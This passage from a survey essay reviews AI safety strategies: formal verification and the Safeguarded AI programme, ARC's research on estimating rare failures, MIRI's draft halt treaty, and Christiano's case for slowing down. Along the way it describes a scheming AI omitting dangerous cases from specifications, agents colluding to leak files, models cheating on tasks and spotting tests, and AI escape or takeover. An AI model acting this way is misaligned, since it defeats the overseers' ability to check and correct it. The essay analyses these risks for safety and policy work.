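A correct proof doesn't guarantee safety if its model of the world is wrong. If disturbances to the reactor can actually reach three degrees a minute, the deviation can approach 15 degrees and the reactor can overheat, even though the proof is still valid for the original model. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Scientist AI has the same weakness, since it also depends on a model of the world.

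Dalrymple and colleagues would deal with this by using several world models and assuming worse conditions than they expect. If the reactor's designers had assumed disturbances of up to two degrees, the same calculation would have given a limit of exactly ten. Ammann adds monitoring during use, so that a backup controller could take over if the temperature started to change in ways the model ruled out. These measures are sensible but work best for machines whose physics people understand. A superintelligence might cause harm through a mechanism that nobody had thought to include in the models.

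Specifications are hard to write too. "Within ten degrees" is easy to check, but "harms no one" requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to define, and suggest defining them for particular settings or using several specifications at once. That could work for a power grid, but it is much harder to see how anyone would specify a safe research proposal or piece of political advice, whose effects depend on what people do with it.

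As AI takes over finding proofs, people mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Ammann's programme is building tools that help people examine these, for instance by showing them counterexamples. But AI would also help write the specifications, and a scheming AI would do better to tamper with them than with the proof. It could leave a dangerous case out of the specification and then give a valid proof that the system meets the specification. Ammann says how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

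There are also mathematical limits on verifying that an agent is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent that combines a language model with a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can decide but may take far too long. This does not rule out guaranteed safe AI, because developers don't have to judge every possible agent. They can use only the agents they can prove safe, though this would mean rejecting some useful ones.

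Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can. Safety proofs for a large collective therefore have to cover how its members interact.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has done

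The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple founded it hoping to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its actions.

ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a phase that would have funded a team to train specialised AI for the programme. ARIA (2025) said it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. It moved the phase's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

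ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focuses on cybersecurity. Its page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has dropped a planned second phase on physical systems, though earlier projects continue. Researchers on one of these have interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

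The best precedent is HACMS, an older programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort needed for such proofs used to rise steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this. If it succeeds, developers could contain AI agents much more securely, and an agent that escaped could hack fewer systems. These improvements would help during the transition but would not show that a superintelligence was safe.

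### A fallback if present methods fail

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to understand neural networks well enough that developers no longer have to judge them by their behaviour. It doesn't try to avoid agents. Paul Christiano returned as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

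Tests are bad at finding rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion requests, a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching it, but a model that handles a billion requests a day would do it about once a day. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from the network's internal calculations.

For example, a tiny network might take two inputs, a and b, calculate 3a + 4b, and do something harmful if the result exceeds 25. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the result has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. Harm then requires a result more than five standard deviations above the mean, which has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. A hundred thousand tests would probably find no harmful case, but the calculation gives the probability without running the network.

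If a and b always have the same value, however, the standard deviation is 7 and the chance of harm is about one in 5,600. An estimate that left out this connection would be wrong by a factor of about 600. ARC therefore has to find the hidden structure in a network, including parts that look harmless separately but cause harm together.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out how this might lead to an aligned AI:

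1. Watch the network during training and detect new structure as it forms.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimate of how the network behaves.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, given the inputs the network is likely to receive.
4. Train the network to make that probability smaller.

Watching the training matters because a finished network might be impossible to decipher. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code could learn only what the program does.

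ARC has made the most progress on simple networks with random weights. It has an algorithm that estimates their average output more efficiently than running them on random inputs. ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every kind of network, an idea it calls the matching sampling principle. But a trained network is full of structure that a random one lacks. ARC is still studying how to find and use this structure, and writes in the same post that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". It has also spent little time on realistic inputs or on what to align a model to.

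Christiano says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern in their fields. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. That would leave researchers some time to try something else, which is an advantage in a backup plan.

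### Whether these systems can compete with agents

A safe system won't help much if companies build dangerous agents because they are more useful. Bengio told TIME, in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, that people don't need agents to benefit from AI. He has a good case in science. If a predictor found two theories of a disease about equally likely, it could work out which experiment would best tell them apart, and people could carry it out. This would be slower than letting an agent run the laboratory, but in fields where experiments take months, the difference might be small.

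The case is weaker in software and business, where customers want the AI to finish the job. If an agent needs a minute for each step and a person takes ten minutes to approve and carry out a predictor's suggestion, the agent is roughly ten times as fast. This is presumably why the agent version of Scientist AI matters so much commercially. Bengio argues that the new design need not cost more than current ones, that developers could build it in stages, and that it might be more capable as well as more honest. Nobody has shown this at the scale of a leading model. Wiblin also reports that critics argue Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match.

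Guaranteed safe AI could compete best where mistakes are expensive. AI already writes software faster than people can check it, so a company might pay extra for code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Proofs could also speed up work that would otherwise wait for human review. But a company that wanted an AI to run its marketing or plan its research would have no specification to check the AI's work against, so it would probably buy an ordinary agent.

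Bengio responds to the race by arguing that it makes no sense to have untrustworthy models design their own successors. An honest predictor could give people better advice about whether a successor was safe, even if its developers never used it for anything else. But the predictor would have to exist before people judged the successor's safety, and LawZero can't make the leading companies wait for it.

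## Halting until alignment is solved

Governments could make the leading companies wait for a safer design, which LawZero can't do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks no existing plan for the transition to superintelligence is good enough, and wants governments to agree internationally to stop all progress towards it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case for halting in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team summarise the book's thesis as the claim that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry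 takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

An earlier agenda from the same team, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, using ratings that reflect the team's own judgement.

| Response | Losing control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
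|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project that races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The agenda distinguishes a halt from an "Off Switch", which is the legal, technical and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI work on demand. Someone who doubts that a halt is necessary could still want the switch to exist.

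### One critical try

MIRI's main argument against the other plans is that an alignment method will have been tested only on systems too weak to take over, but must work the first time it is used on a system that could. Yudkowsky called this the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*. Rocket engineers blew up many rockets before they trusted one with a crew, but alignment researchers would have to succeed on the first try with everyone's lives at stake.

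Scheming makes this worse, because a scheming model would behave well until it expected to win. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved far easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them.

A common reply is that if each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, the first that could take over will closely resemble one that developers have already studied at length. Suppose developers started with no idea how reliable a method was, and it has worked on 20 systems in a row. If the next system is another case of the same kind, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 21/22, or about 95%, chance that the method works again.

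Now suppose there is a 30% chance that being able to take over changes how a system behaves. If it does, the earlier successes are irrelevant, and the method has only a 50% chance of working. The overall chance of success falls to 82%, and taking 40 smaller steps instead of 20 raises it to just 83%. Small steps deal well with problems that grow gradually, but they barely reduce the risk that the critical step differs in kind from the earlier ones.

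There are reasons to think it won't be entirely different. Whether an AI could take over depends on how many copies are running, who is watching them and what other AIs would do, so the AI may misjudge its chances and try too early, which would warn developers. Something like this may already have happened. Christiano argues that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. It differed mainly in that the AIs did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

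This counts against the idea that dangerous failures stay hidden until it is too late. But a warning helps only if developers fix the cause, and Christiano says models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Developers could also put an AI in a simulation where a takeover seems possible and see what it does. This works only if the AI believes the simulation is real. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

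Another reply is that AI could do the alignment research before anyone builds a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today. But they suspect that the first AIs capable of such research won't be good enough to finish it quickly, and that better ones would be more dangerous.

The argument from one critical try shows that tests alone can't justify much confidence, but concluding that failure is likely also requires MIRI's further claim that alignment is very hard. MIRI isn't alone in doubting existing plans, since Greenblatt and Larsen are pessimistic about their own roadmap too.

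### The draft treaty

The US and China would lead the treaty and form its first executive council. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, took about four times the upper limit. People could still use existing models. Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

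The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers get around the limits on computing. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² after a little over four years, and developers could train it without permission. A single invention can also weaken the limits suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

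Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, which makes these measures more practical than they sound. A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres used to build superintelligence, including those of countries that never signed.

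Plan A would let people use AI up to expert level, but MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate AI research. Stopping that early may no longer be possible. Scher and colleagues wrote that models as of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. They warned that once models could, inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as what they train, which is harder and more invasive. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If so, a treaty signed now would need the extra controls from the start.

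### What would end the halt

A halt belongs in a roadmap only if there is a way for it to end. Under MIRI's agenda, the halt would last until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. The agenda also lists "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

The draft treaty has unlimited duration, and its articles on duration and revision contain no test for ending it. The council would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the treaty only by consensus, so either the US or China could keep the main restrictions in place. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting them:

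- alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in October 2025, calls for a ban on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

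Neither document says how much agreement is enough. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything. Consensus might mean that this share has fallen to 5%, or that hardly anyone still puts the risk above 1%. The result would also depend on which experts are asked, since company researchers may have money at stake and many people go into alignment research because they are already worried. Governments could make manipulation harder by choosing the panel, the question and the threshold before the halt begins.

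Public support is easier to measure, through votes or repeated polls, but the treaty lets the council decide whatever the public thinks. People would also need to know what they were agreeing to. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz argues that nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence. Many people don't want to hand the future over to AI, but he says every known alternative looks worse once a superintelligence exists.

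The condition about solving alignment problems is hard to reconcile with MIRI's own argument. If success in aligning weak systems is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, thirty years of such success shouldn't end the halt.

The condition makes more sense if researchers have to show understanding as well as good results. For example, they could publish predictions of what goals a training method will produce, then train models of very different sizes and designs to check. Or one team could give models hidden goals and another could try to identify them from the models' internal workings. If a theory kept passing such tests, people would have a reason to trust it for systems they hadn't tested, much as engineers trust mechanics when they design a bridge longer than any before it. Applying the theory to superintelligence would still be an extrapolation, but it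 would be based on tested understanding as well as a record of good behaviour. The treaty allows these experiments below its computing limit.

### Making people smarter first

A halt could also give people time to become more capable of solving the problem, a route Yudkowsky has long favoured. It narrows the gap between human supervisors and the AI they oversee by improving the supervisors, and it starts with minds whose values are at least familiar.

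Biological enhancement is slow. Suppose parents choose among ten embryos with a genetic test that explains 10% of the variation in IQ scores. Siblings share much of their DNA, so the test's predictions have a standard deviation of only about 3.4 points within a family. The best of ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean, a gain of around five points. The child would then need more than twenty years to become a researcher. Larger genetic changes might do more, but they would take as long to produce researchers. Greenblatt considers strong enhancement of adults even more speculative than brain emulation.

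Researchers would emulate a brain by scanning it finely enough to map its cells and connections, working out how each part behaves, and running the resulting model on a computer. Emulated people could think fast enough to keep up with AI systems and judge research that nobody can check by experiment, so other people would not have to trust an AI's judgement.

Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that emulation could arrive within three to five years of the first fairly powerful AIs. This would take huge amounts of AI labour, possibly trillions of dollars, and perhaps emergency government powers, a level of support he thinks is somewhat unlikely. He thinks emulation would be very hard even if the US government provides one to three years of lead time, and almost hopeless if a company has only months. He doesn't know how anyone would tell early on whether it was promising enough to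 justify the cost.

Science is still far from emulating a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how the connections change as a person learns. Small errors in the emulation might also alter the person's judgement or values, and even a perfect copy might misuse the power that comes from running faster than a human and being duplicated many times.

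Greenblatt's estimate also doesn't apply to MIRI's halt, because it assumes powerful AI labour, which the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues even leave open the possibility of restricting connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Under their treaty, people might have to wait for neuroscience to advance at its ordinary pace or for a generation of children to grow up. Smarter people would still have only one critical try, though they might be better at noticing that they weren't ready.

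### Slowing down now to be able to stop later

In the Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano argued for slowing down without relying on MIRI's near-certainty of disaster. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. By a takeover he means that AIs decide what happens on Earth and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person fighting the US military.

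The table combines estimates from the lectures with those in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Event | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Something like a coin flip | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| AI takeover within three years | "High risk" | Realistic policy responses |
| Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | Development doesn't slow |
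| Loss of control within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Much higher if developers go at full speed without precautions |

Christiano stresses that he did not base these numbers on a model or a comparable past event, but they are roughly consistent with each other. If people lose control only to a superintelligence, a one in three chance of building one and a 10% chance of losing control imply about a 30% chance of disaster once one exists.

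He wants to slow down now because developers may be unable to stop later. A company might build a dangerous model and decide not to use it, but another country could steal it, leaving the company in a close race with somebody less careful. Its managers might also fail to notice the danger in time. Suppose a company needs nine months to secure its models against theft, and at the old pace of progress it is a year away from building a model that must not be stolen. It has three months to spare. If the pace doubles, the model arrives in six months, three months before the security is ready.

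This is close to MIRI's idea of building an off switch first. But Christiano calls current alignment fixes "promising but partial", and he leaves open whether developers will need to stop or only slow down. He doesn't expect progress to slow by itself, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence it will in the next four years.

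Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but points out several ways a bad incident might stop short of a takeover. For instance, an AI that seized control of its own score might want nothing further, or people might notice in time. He suspects many people doubt that such an incident could grow out of control at all. Christiano's case for better security is strong even if those doubters are right, because a developer that can't protect its models from theft can't carry out any plan that involves a pause.

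### The case against halting

The most obvious problem with a halt is that rivals could keep going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A halt that lasts decades therefore has to cover the whole world.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that they don't expect a treaty, because the Senate would have to ratify it and the technology to verify that China had stopped isn't ready. They expect an AI accident that kills many people to push Trump and Xi into a direct deal, and they want enforcement tools ready for it. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the alignment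 method called debate, told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could probably bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it, though the heads of AI companies only want to act together.

Enforcing a halt could lead to war or abuse of power. In its agenda, MIRI rates the risk of war under a halt as low, but the treaty would allow air strikes on data centres in countries that had never joined. The rating is plausible only if nearly all governments come to share MIRI's fear of superintelligence. An authoritarian government could also abuse the lasting powers that inspectors would need over researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues answer that on the present course, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

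A halt would also limit alignment research. MIRI itself expects the hardest problems to appear only in more capable systems, which researchers could not build during a halt. Researchers would also lose the help of better AI, which is partly why Greenblatt and Larsen would pause later than MIRI. They would still have plenty to study in existing models, which nobody fully understands. But useful alignment work can be hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback to direct AI systems better. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Geoffrey Hinton credits the technique with making the public release of chatbots possible. A strict ban on better training methods might have prevented its development.

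Another objection to halting is that it would sacrifice benefits. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discuss the cancer cures that would be lost to an eighteen-month pause. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models, which could still transform medicine. This only partly answers the objection, because a superintelligence might do far more.

The number of deaths a halt would fail to prevent depends on how long it lasts. About 60 million people die each year. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 0.375% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. A thirty-year halt would then have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 11 percentage points to save lives overall. Yudkowsky and Soares would think that trade clearly worthwhile. Someone who put the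 risk at 10% could support a halt of up to about 27 years if it removed the risk completely, and a much shorter one if it removed only part of it. Counting future generations would justify a longer halt, since extinction would prevent them from ever living.
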